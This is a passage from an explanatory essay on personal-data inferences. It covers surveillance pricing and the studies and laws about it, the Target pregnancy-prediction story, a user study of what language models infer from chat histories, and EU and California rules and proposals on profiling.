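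Customers could also adapt. If people knew that using a certain email provider lowered their chance of getting credit, they could switch providers, and the clue would become less useful. Buying a different phone is harder for the people the lender is trying to avoid.

### Two buyers and one free product

Just as a lender predicts whether someone will pay, a shop can predict how much each customer is willing to pay and charge them different prices. Critics call this *surveillance pricing* when it relies on personal data. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026) describes it as offering the same product to two people at two prices.

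The effect on buyers depends on how much their willingness to pay differs. Suppose a seller's product costs nothing to make and has two potential buyers. A buyer's *surplus* is the most they would have paid minus the price they pay.

| The buyers would pay | Best single price | Seller earns | Buyers' surplus | Seller earns with individual prices | Buyers' surplus with individual prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
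| 10 and 6 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 and 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

In the first case, the seller does best by charging 6, because two sales at 6 bring in more than one sale at 10. The first buyer keeps a surplus of 4. If the seller knows what each person would pay, it charges 10 and 6, and that surplus goes to the seller.

In the second case, one sale at 10 earns more than two at 4, so a seller limited to a single price charges 10 and the second buyer goes without. With individual prices, both buyers get the product, the first for 10 and the second for 4. The second buyer gains no surplus, because the product is worth only 4 to them, but the first buyer is no worse off.

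The table assumes that the seller has no competitors and knows exactly what people would pay. If the seller overestimates what the first buyer would pay and charges 11, it loses the sale. A cautious seller therefore charges a little less than its estimate, which leaves buyers with some surplus. A competitor could also use the same data to offer the first buyer a lower price.

### What happened at ZipRecruiter

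*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) measured the effect of individual pricing on real customers. ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs, charged small businesses $99 a month. In a first experiment, it offered new customers randomly chosen prices from $19 to $399. The researchers used the results to estimate how much each kind of business would pay, based on what customers had said about themselves when they registered. They then tested individual prices based on these estimates in a second experiment.

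According to their estimates, the best single price would raise profits by 55 percent over profits at $99. Individual prices would add a further 19 percent, for a total gain of about 86 percent. Most of the gain would therefore come from charging everyone a higher price, which ZipRecruiter could have done without profiling anyone.

More than 60 percent of customers would pay less with individual prices than with the best single price, yet customers as a whole would lose surplus. For example, if six customers save $10 each and four pay $30 more each, most customers gain but the group loses $60. The best single price was also well above the $99 charged before the experiment, so some of the customers who gain from individual prices would still pay more than they had before.

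The customers were businesses that had answered questions about themselves, whereas a supermarket would have to infer willingness to pay from receipts and clicks. That might be harder, though the supermarket would see thousands of purchases at different prices.

### What the FTC found

In January 2025, the FTC published the first results of its *Surveillance Pricing 6(b) Study*, based on documents from six companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. These companies had at least 250 clients, from grocery shops to clothing retailers. The tools could use a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the items left in an online basket.

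The FTC illustrated this with invented examples because it couldn't reveal the companies' confidential information. In one, a shop works out that a customer is a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of their search results. The price of each thermometer stays the same, but the parent may well pay more. The study therefore shows what the tools can do, but not how many shops charge individual prices or how much extra anyone pays.

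The agency's October 2026 orders may provide that, because they went to companies that set prices themselves, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*).

### When two shoppers see different prices

The price you see online is, increasingly, probably not the one everyone else sees, according to Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). But different prices don't show that a shop has used anyone's profile. Two people might see different prices because they looked at different times, live in different places or were put in different groups in a random test.

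For *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), the Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and a partner organisation asked 437 volunteers to check prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Shoppers looking at the same item in the same shop at the same time saw prices that differed by up to 23 percent. Instacart said that it had assigned the prices at random and hadn't used personal data, and nothing in the volunteers' results contradicts this. The company stopped the tests within a month.

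The other well-known cases vary in how much they reveal:

| Case | What set the price | Evidence that a profile was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Target's app | Whether the phone was in the shop or the car park | None beyond location |
| Hotel rooms in New York | Whether the browser appeared to be in San Francisco or elsewhere | None beyond location |
| Instacart | Random test, according to the company | None |
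| Ride-hailing | Low phone battery, according to a whistleblower | One person's account |
| Kroger's digital price tags | The company can change them quickly | None; Kroger denies using personal data |
| Kroger's coupons | Mainly past purchases | Kroger says so itself |

Target paid $5 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit over its app, which offered lower prices in the car park than inside the shop. The ride-hailing claim is more disturbing, because someone with a dying phone may have no other way to get home. The New York City Council cited it to support a ban. But Smalley notes that public evidence of surveillance pricing is limited, and the clearest case in the table is the ordinary coupon.

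A better test would use two sets of accounts, one with a history of luxury shopping and the other of bargain hunting. Testers would look up the same item from the same place at the same moment. If the shop tests prices at random, they will also vary within each set, so only a consistent gap between the sets would suggest that the profile affects the price.

Prices based on location can still be discriminatory. ProPublica found in *The Tiger Mom Tax* (2015) that The Princeton Review, a tutoring company, charged different prices for the same online course depending on the customer's postal code. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price. The company said it set prices by region without considering ethnicity. That may be true, but postal codes are also a proxy for ethnicity.

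### Are personal prices just discounts?

Retailers' main defence is that personal prices are mostly discounts, and that students and pensioners have had discounts for years. Their best argument is that a ban on individual prices would leave the buyer who would pay 4 in the earlier example without the product. The ZipRecruiter results suggest that such people can be the majority.

Calling a price a discount doesn't show who gains from it, though. Suppose a shop raises the price of cheese from $4 to $5 and sends most of its customers a $1 coupon. Those customers still pay $4, and the rest pay $5. The shop has raised the price only for customers without a coupon, even though every personal offer it sent was a discount.

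Shoppers also lose some bargaining power. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that consumers used to be "essentially anonymous" when a shop set its prices. A shop that had to guess what the average customer would pay often charged Anna less than she was willing to pay.

### Disclosure rules and bans

US law has changed quickly, mostly in states and cities:

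| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Shops must disclose personalised prices | In force since November 2025 |
| New York State | Ban | Legislature passed it in June 2026; still unsigned in mid-November |
| New Jersey | Ban | Signed in July 2026 |
| Maryland and Connecticut | Bans | Enacted |
| Seattle | Ban | Signed in October 2026 |
| New York City | Ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation | Council passed it 44-5 in November 2026 |

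In New York State, a shop that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" near the price. The law took effect after a federal judge dismissed a challenge from the National Retail Federation. The shop doesn't have to reveal which data it used, or whether the customer is paying more or less than other people, so a shopper who sees the notice can't tell if trying another shop is worth the trouble. EU law has required a similar disclosure since 2022.

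The bans differ in what they cover. New Jersey's applies to grocery shopping and covers data that shops collect online or through in-store sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the state also banned new electronic shelf labels for a year. These labels make it easier to change prices quickly, but they are poorly suited to charging individual shoppers different prices because everyone in the aisle can read them.

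New York's statewide ban could still change. Governor Kathy Hochul hadn't signed it by mid-November, and its supporters worry that she will weaken it by negotiating amendments. New York City's version could affect people elsewhere. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports expects some companies to change their prices across the country instead of running a separate system for one city.

The city's ban exempts loyalty programmes and other discounts that are "legitimate and transparent". This protects the student discount, but it may also protect coupons like Kroger's. A New Yorker whose supermarket had secretly classed them as "non-loyal" could see that other customers were getting better offers. To challenge this, they would have to argue that a discount isn't transparent if the shop won't explain who gets it.

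## Inappropriate inferences and what can be done about them

A true inference can harm someone even if no company uses it to set a price or fill a job. Suppose Anna is pregnant and hasn't told anyone. A shop infers from her receipts that she is pregnant and posts her coupons for nappies. The coupons would save her money, but if her mother opens the envelope, Anna loses the chance to break the news herself.

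Selling the inference could do more damage. Anna doesn't mind a cashier seeing what she buys, but an employer who learned from her groceries that she will soon need maternity leave might decide not to promote her.

People who share their data can also expose people who don't. The shop recognises a pregnant customer's purchases only because other women have told it that they are pregnant. The legal scholar Scott Peppet argues in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011) that even not sharing can reveal information. Suppose five customers will cost a health insurer $100, $200, $300, $400 and $500 a year, and each can prove it by sharing data from a fitness tracker. If nobody shares, the insurer charges everyone the average, $300. The two cheapest customers share their data to get a lower price. The other three now cost $400 on average, so the $300 customer shares too. That raises the average to $450, and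 the $400 customer follows. The insurer then knows that the last customer will cost $500, even though he has shared nothing.

### Target and the pregnant teenager

The best-known example of an unwelcome inference comes from *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, a February 2012 article by the journalist Charles Duhigg in the New York Times Magazine. It describes how Andrew Pole, a statistician at the American retailer Target, learned to predict which customers were pregnant. Pole first looked for changes in what women bought after they had joined Target's baby-shower registry and given their due dates.

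An extract in Truthdig's *Target Knows Your Secrets* lists some of the purchases that signaled pregnancy. Many women stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc in the first 20 weeks. Suddenly buying scent-free soap and extra-big bags of cotton balls suggested that the baby was nearly due. Pole combined about 25 products into a pregnancy score and estimated due dates closely enough for Target to time its coupons.

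Duhigg then tells the story that made the article famous. A man walked into a Target near Minneapolis, furious that the company had sent baby coupons to his daughter, who was still at school. The manager apologised. When he phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father admitted that his daughter was due in August.

There is good evidence for the model, because Pole had described Target's work in a talk available online. The evidence for the story is much weaker. Duhigg heard the story from an unnamed employee who had taken part in the conversation, and nobody has publicly identified the father, the daughter or the manager. In Machine Learning Times, the person who introduced Duhigg to Pole also calls the story anonymous. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements were inaccurate, but didn't say which ones.

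The AI Incident Database's *Target pregnancy prediction algorithm* wrongly places the family in Atlanta. It probably confuses them with another example in Duhigg's article, in which a Target employee imagines a 23-year-old shopper in Atlanta with an 87 percent chance of being pregnant. The 87 percent is also made up, so it isn't evidence of the model's accuracy.

Even if the conversation took place, it doesn't show that the model had detected the daughter's pregnancy. She might have joined the registry herself, or the coupons might have reached her by chance. If Target had mailed them to 50,000 randomly chosen homes with a teenage daughter, and 1 percent of the daughters were pregnant, 500 fathers could have told this story. The AI Incident Database also lists a 2020 article whose headline denies that Target knew before the father did, but nobody has disproved the story.

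Duhigg also quotes an unnamed Target executive, who said that when customers found the coupons creepy, the company put advertisements for things like lawnmowers next to the ones for nappies so that the baby offers looked random. Target kept making the same inferences but hid them from customers.

### A request for sick leave

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is one way to explain what is wrong with such a use. She describes each flow of information by the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. A flow is suspect if any of these departs from the norms of the setting.

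Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, give the example of a woman who asks ChatGPT to improve an email requesting sick leave. She has woken up with a fever again, but offers to send a client some work that night. From this, a language model can infer that she may have a lasting health problem and feel under pressure at work. Suppose the chatbot company then passed those inferences to a life insurer:

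| | Improving the email | Informing the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | The chatbot company |
| Recipient | The chatbot | A life insurer |
| Information | She has a fever again | She may have a lasting illness |
| Terms | Help me write to my manager | None that she agreed to |

A woman told a writing assistant about a symptom, and an insurer received something close to a diagnosis that she never gave anyone. The information is still about her, but both its content and its recipient have changed.

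In Nissenbaum's theory, breaking a norm isn't automatically wrong, because a new flow of information may serve the purposes of the setting better than the old one. If the chatbot used the same inference to suggest that she see a doctor about her recurring fever, it would also do more than she asked. But the information would stay in the conversation and might help her, so she would have much less reason to object.

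The theory works best in settings with a clear purpose. Most people agree on what a doctor may do with information about a patient's symptoms. A chatbot is harder to judge because the same person may use it for recipes, legal questions and confessions. Norms can also change to match common practice. If chatbots based advertisements on people's illnesses for ten years, users would come to expect it, and the practice would pass a test that relied only on expectations.

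### How users judged inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues also tested what people expect. They adapted Shaikh and colleagues' General User Model to process exported ChatGPT histories, and showed 18 regular users what a language model could infer about them. Each person rated six inferences they had picked and six that the tool had flagged as especially sensitive. One person had only 11 inferences, so the total was 215.

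People were mostly curious. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 4.33 for feeling interested, 1.67 for upset and 1.72 for afraid. One participant compared the results to a journal. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and their comfort depended heavily on whether they had seen it coming:

| Type of inference or use | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 4.82 |
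| Intrusive but not surprising | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 1.74 |
| The AI platform uses it to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers use it to target advertisements | 2.58 |
| Outside services use it to act for the user | 2.34 |

Errors were a major cause of discomfort. For example, one participant pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Going by the study's percentages, people rated about 34 of the 215 inferences as inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 of those (roughly two-thirds). They were uncomfortable with only 15 of the 166 accurate ones (9 percent).

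Some accurate inferences were still inappropriate. Participants thought the system didn't need to know 23 of the 166. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another felt violated by an inference that linked legal records to gender identity, which seemed dangerous to them in the current political climate.

These users may be more relaxed about the inferences than most people. They rated their familiarity with AI at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and they had agreed to let a research tool read their chats. They saw the inferences in private, without losing a job or paying a higher premium because of them. Still, the nine participants with high privacy concerns were also fairly comfortable with the AI platform using the inferences (3.56).

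The ratings for the platform and for advertisers differ widely, but that difference is hard to apply to ChatGPT's own advertising. OpenAI says it uses ChatGPT's memories of people to choose advertisements without showing those memories to advertisers. The study had no separate question about that arrangement, so it is unclear whether users would rate it closer to 3.75 or to 2.58.

### What people can do about a profile

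Participants wanted to correct the wrong inferences and restrict who could use the accurate ones. They would need to see their profiles to do either, but a company can show people only what it has put into words. Anna couldn't make sense of an embedding, and if a shop reached her through a lookalike audience, there may be no entry about her to disclose. She could read a profile written in plain sentences, but so could anyone who picked up her unlocked phone.

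**Correcting a profile** works for simple facts. Hazem Salem could prove to Kroger that he is a man, but he can't prove that his "cruise likelihood" should be 2 instead of 6. Sometimes a correction reveals more than the error did. If a data broker has concluded that Anna has cancer because she drives her father to the clinic, she can explain the mistake only by revealing that her father has cancer. Even then, companies that have already bought her record may keep the old version.

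**Deleting an inference** may achieve little if the company keeps the data behind it. If Ben makes the shop delete its prediction that he is 27, the shop can calculate it again the next day from the same two numbers and the same formula. Deleting the two numbers would prevent this until the shop collected enough new data about him to replace them. Removing Ben from the data used to fit the formula would hardly change the formula, because that data includes thousands of other customers.

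A company could promise not to infer certain things, such as pregnancy. But a recommender with no "pregnant" label may still show prams to pregnant women. To check for this, the company has to know who is pregnant, which it promised not to infer, so it could test the system on volunteers who have told it they are pregnant. Language models can also screen inferences before they are stored, though some privacy violations still got past Shaikh and colleagues' audit.

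**Keeping the profile on the person's own device** prevents the company from browsing or selling it. But the device has to send something out for the profile to be useful to anyone else. If Anna's phone requests an advertisement for prams, the advertising company can guess that she has a baby or is expecting one.

Google tried to limit this with Topics, a feature of its Chrome browser. Chrome sorted the websites a person visited into interests such as fitness, and picked the top five each week. A participating site could get one topic for each of the last three weeks. About 5 percent of the time Chrome gave a random topic instead, so no single topic was certain. Google left sensitive subjects off the list. In October 2025 it announced that it would retire the feature because few companies had adopted it. Topics also didn't prevent manipulation, which doesn't require data to leave the phone.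 Ben's betting app could predict on his phone when he loses control, and offer him a free bet at that moment.

Finally, people can hide some of the data used to make predictions about them. In the earlier example, a man who had Liked five pages that each doubled the odds of being gay had a predicted probability of 59 percent. Hiding two of those Likes would lower it to 26 percent. But he would need to know which of his Likes to hide, and it is hard to guess that pages like *Desperate Housewives* are predictive.

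In *Enhancing Transparency and Control When Drawing Data-Driven Inferences About Individuals* (2017), Daizhuo Chen and colleagues tested a "cloaking device" that shows users which Facebook Likes led to an inference and lets them withhold those Likes. People usually had to hide only a small share of their Likes to block an inference, and false inferences were easier to block than true ones. But a simple change to the model forced people to hide far more, so the method depends on the company's cooperation. Tools that reword a user's messages to a chatbot, such as Attribution Shield, don't need the company's help, but they can make the chatbot's answers less useful.

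### When an inference counts as sensitive in Europe

Since people can do only so much by themselves, a lot depends on what the law requires of companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines *profiling* as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their health, finances, interests or movements. Profiling is legal if the company has a valid basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't outweigh. People have an absolute right to stop companies from profiling them for direct marketing. Tanya O'Carroll used the British version of this right against Meta.

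Stricter rules apply to *special-category data*, which covers health, sexual orientation, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and a few other subjects. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

The GDPR bans processing data "revealing" some of these things, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 (2022) that this can include data that reveals them only indirectly, by inference. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published declarations online, including partners' names. A partner's name isn't on the list of special categories, but readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation from it, so the court held that publishing it counted as processing special-category data.

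In Case C-252/21 (2023), the court applied similar reasoning to Meta, which was linking people's Facebook accounts to their activity on other websites and apps. If someone registers on a gay dating site, for example, the record of that visit can be special-category data. The court held that it doesn't matter whether the information is true or whether Meta was looking for it. Visiting such a site doesn't count as making the information public. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one batch that it can't separate, a single sensitive item brings the whole batch under the ban.

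These rulings would cover the shop's deduction that Anna was pregnant, even if she weren't, and the shop would probably need her explicit consent.

It is much less clear where the protection ends. Likes for Britney Spears helped to predict sexual orientation, so on a literal reading, a record of someone's taste in pop music could be special-category data. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova similarly warned in *The law of everything* (2018) that if nearly all data is personal data, the rules become too demanding to follow. Both of the court's cases involved a strong and obvious link, whereas a Like may shift the odds only slightly. A sensible limit might depend on how much the data changes the probability and what the company does with it, but the two rulings set no such threshold.

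Protecting only what people state openly would be worse. *Sensible Grindr-Daten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that Norway imposed its largest ever data protection fine on Xandr, an advertising firm owned by Microsoft. Xandr had passed data about users of the gay dating app Grindr to many other advertising companies. Those companies could infer that the users were gay even if the users had never said so.

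### Explaining an automated decision

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions, and the EU Court of Justice clarified what that phrase means in case C-203/22 (2025).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the firm had used her data to reach its result. The firm might meet this requirement by telling her how much the result would have changed with different data, for example that she would have passed with two more years at her current address. Giving her only a complicated formula isn't enough. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal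 trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

This helps people who can't get a loan or a phone contract, but does little for those who get worse coupons. The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines say that targeted advertising typically doesn't have a serious enough effect for these rules to apply, though it can if the company exploits a vulnerability. A company can also avoid the rules by having an employee make the decision, provided the employee really can overrule the computer.

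### California's approach

California's privacy law explicitly defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends, behaviour, intelligence or abilities. In a 2022 opinion, the state's Attorney General concluded that consumers can therefore ask to see these inferences, even if the business drew them from public records. The business doesn't have to disclose the algorithm it used.

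Other rights apply less well to inferences. Consumers can ask a business to correct inaccurate information. But their general right to deletion covers information the business collected "from the consumer", which arguably excludes a guess that Kroger made about a Californian. A separate law, the Delete Act, lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker.

California and the EU also differ on whether a company's purpose matters. Californians can limit how a business uses their sensitive information only if the business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about them. In the EU, the court considered Meta's aims irrelevant. The European rule therefore protects people even when a company learns something sensitive by accident, though the Californian rule is easier for an ordinary shop to follow.

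### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. A leaked draft would have protected only data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that this would still have covered a statement such as "I am Muslim", but not a pattern of visits to a health clinic. The change would have undone much of C-184/20 and C-252/21. The Commission dropped it before publishing the proposal, according to *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (Brandstätter, 2025).

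The part of the package that amends the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). The part that amends the GDPR isn't law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The two can negotiate a final text only after that.

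According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. The Council also rejected a Commission proposal that would have helped people hide their traces by letting them refuse tracking once, in their browser, and requiring websites to respect that choice.

The most disputed clause would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any use of personal data lawful if a project involves some AI. Recommenders and advertising models would presumably qualify. Cornelißen describes the change more mildly, because companies already often train AI on this basis, although lawyers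 disagree about whether they may. People would keep their right to object. The main question is whether a company would still have to weigh its interest against the individual's or could assume that its own comes first.

The Commission's proposal could also make profiles harder to see. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes six Uber drivers who used the GDPR to request information about how the company matched, paid and rated them. In 2023, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose much of it. Under the proposal, a company could resist such a request by arguing that the person wants to gather evidence for a dispute rather than protect their data. These aims are hard to separate, because a driver who suspects that an inference about him is wrong will often want to challenge it. The Commission had good reason to worry about requests filed only to burden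 a company, but the change would also affect people with genuine grievances.

### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt think that data protection law pays too much attention to the data companies collect and too little to what they conclude from it. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they propose a new right against "high-risk" inferences. These are inferences that damage someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but influence important decisions. Before using one, a company would have to justify three things:

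- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable.

Two earlier examples show how this could work. A lender that inferred depression from people's movements would fail the reliability requirement. The German furniture shop that judged customers partly by their phones would do better on reliability, but would still have to explain why owning an Android phone is an acceptable reason to refuse someone credit.

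That second question has no statistical answer, which is the main weakness of the proposal. A bank, a regulator and a customer could all understand the same figures and disagree about what is acceptable. Defenders can reply that courts already apply vague standards, such as reasonable care in accident cases, and make them more precise with each judgment. But this takes years, and companies would have to guess what is acceptable in the meantime.

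Critics could also argue that the right has become less necessary. Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote before the rulings on Lithuania, Meta and Dun & Bradstreet, when the court's case law gave people less control over inferences about them. The newer rulings fill part of the gap, but they mostly concern sensitive traits and fully automated decisions. A manager who reads "unreliable" in an applicant's profile and then personally rejects the applicant might therefore not have to justify that word to anyone.

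The reliability requirement could backfire, because a company with a weak inference about Anna's pregnancy could meet it by collecting more of her data. The inference she objected to would then be more accurate, and her protection would depend mostly on the other two requirements.

The right is also hard to apply to a recommender that shows Anna prams without labelling her as pregnant, because the company has no explicit statement about her to justify. A regulator could instead examine the results, as Imana and colleagues did with Facebook's advertisements. This can show that a system treats pregnant women differently, but Anna would still have no specific inference to challenge.
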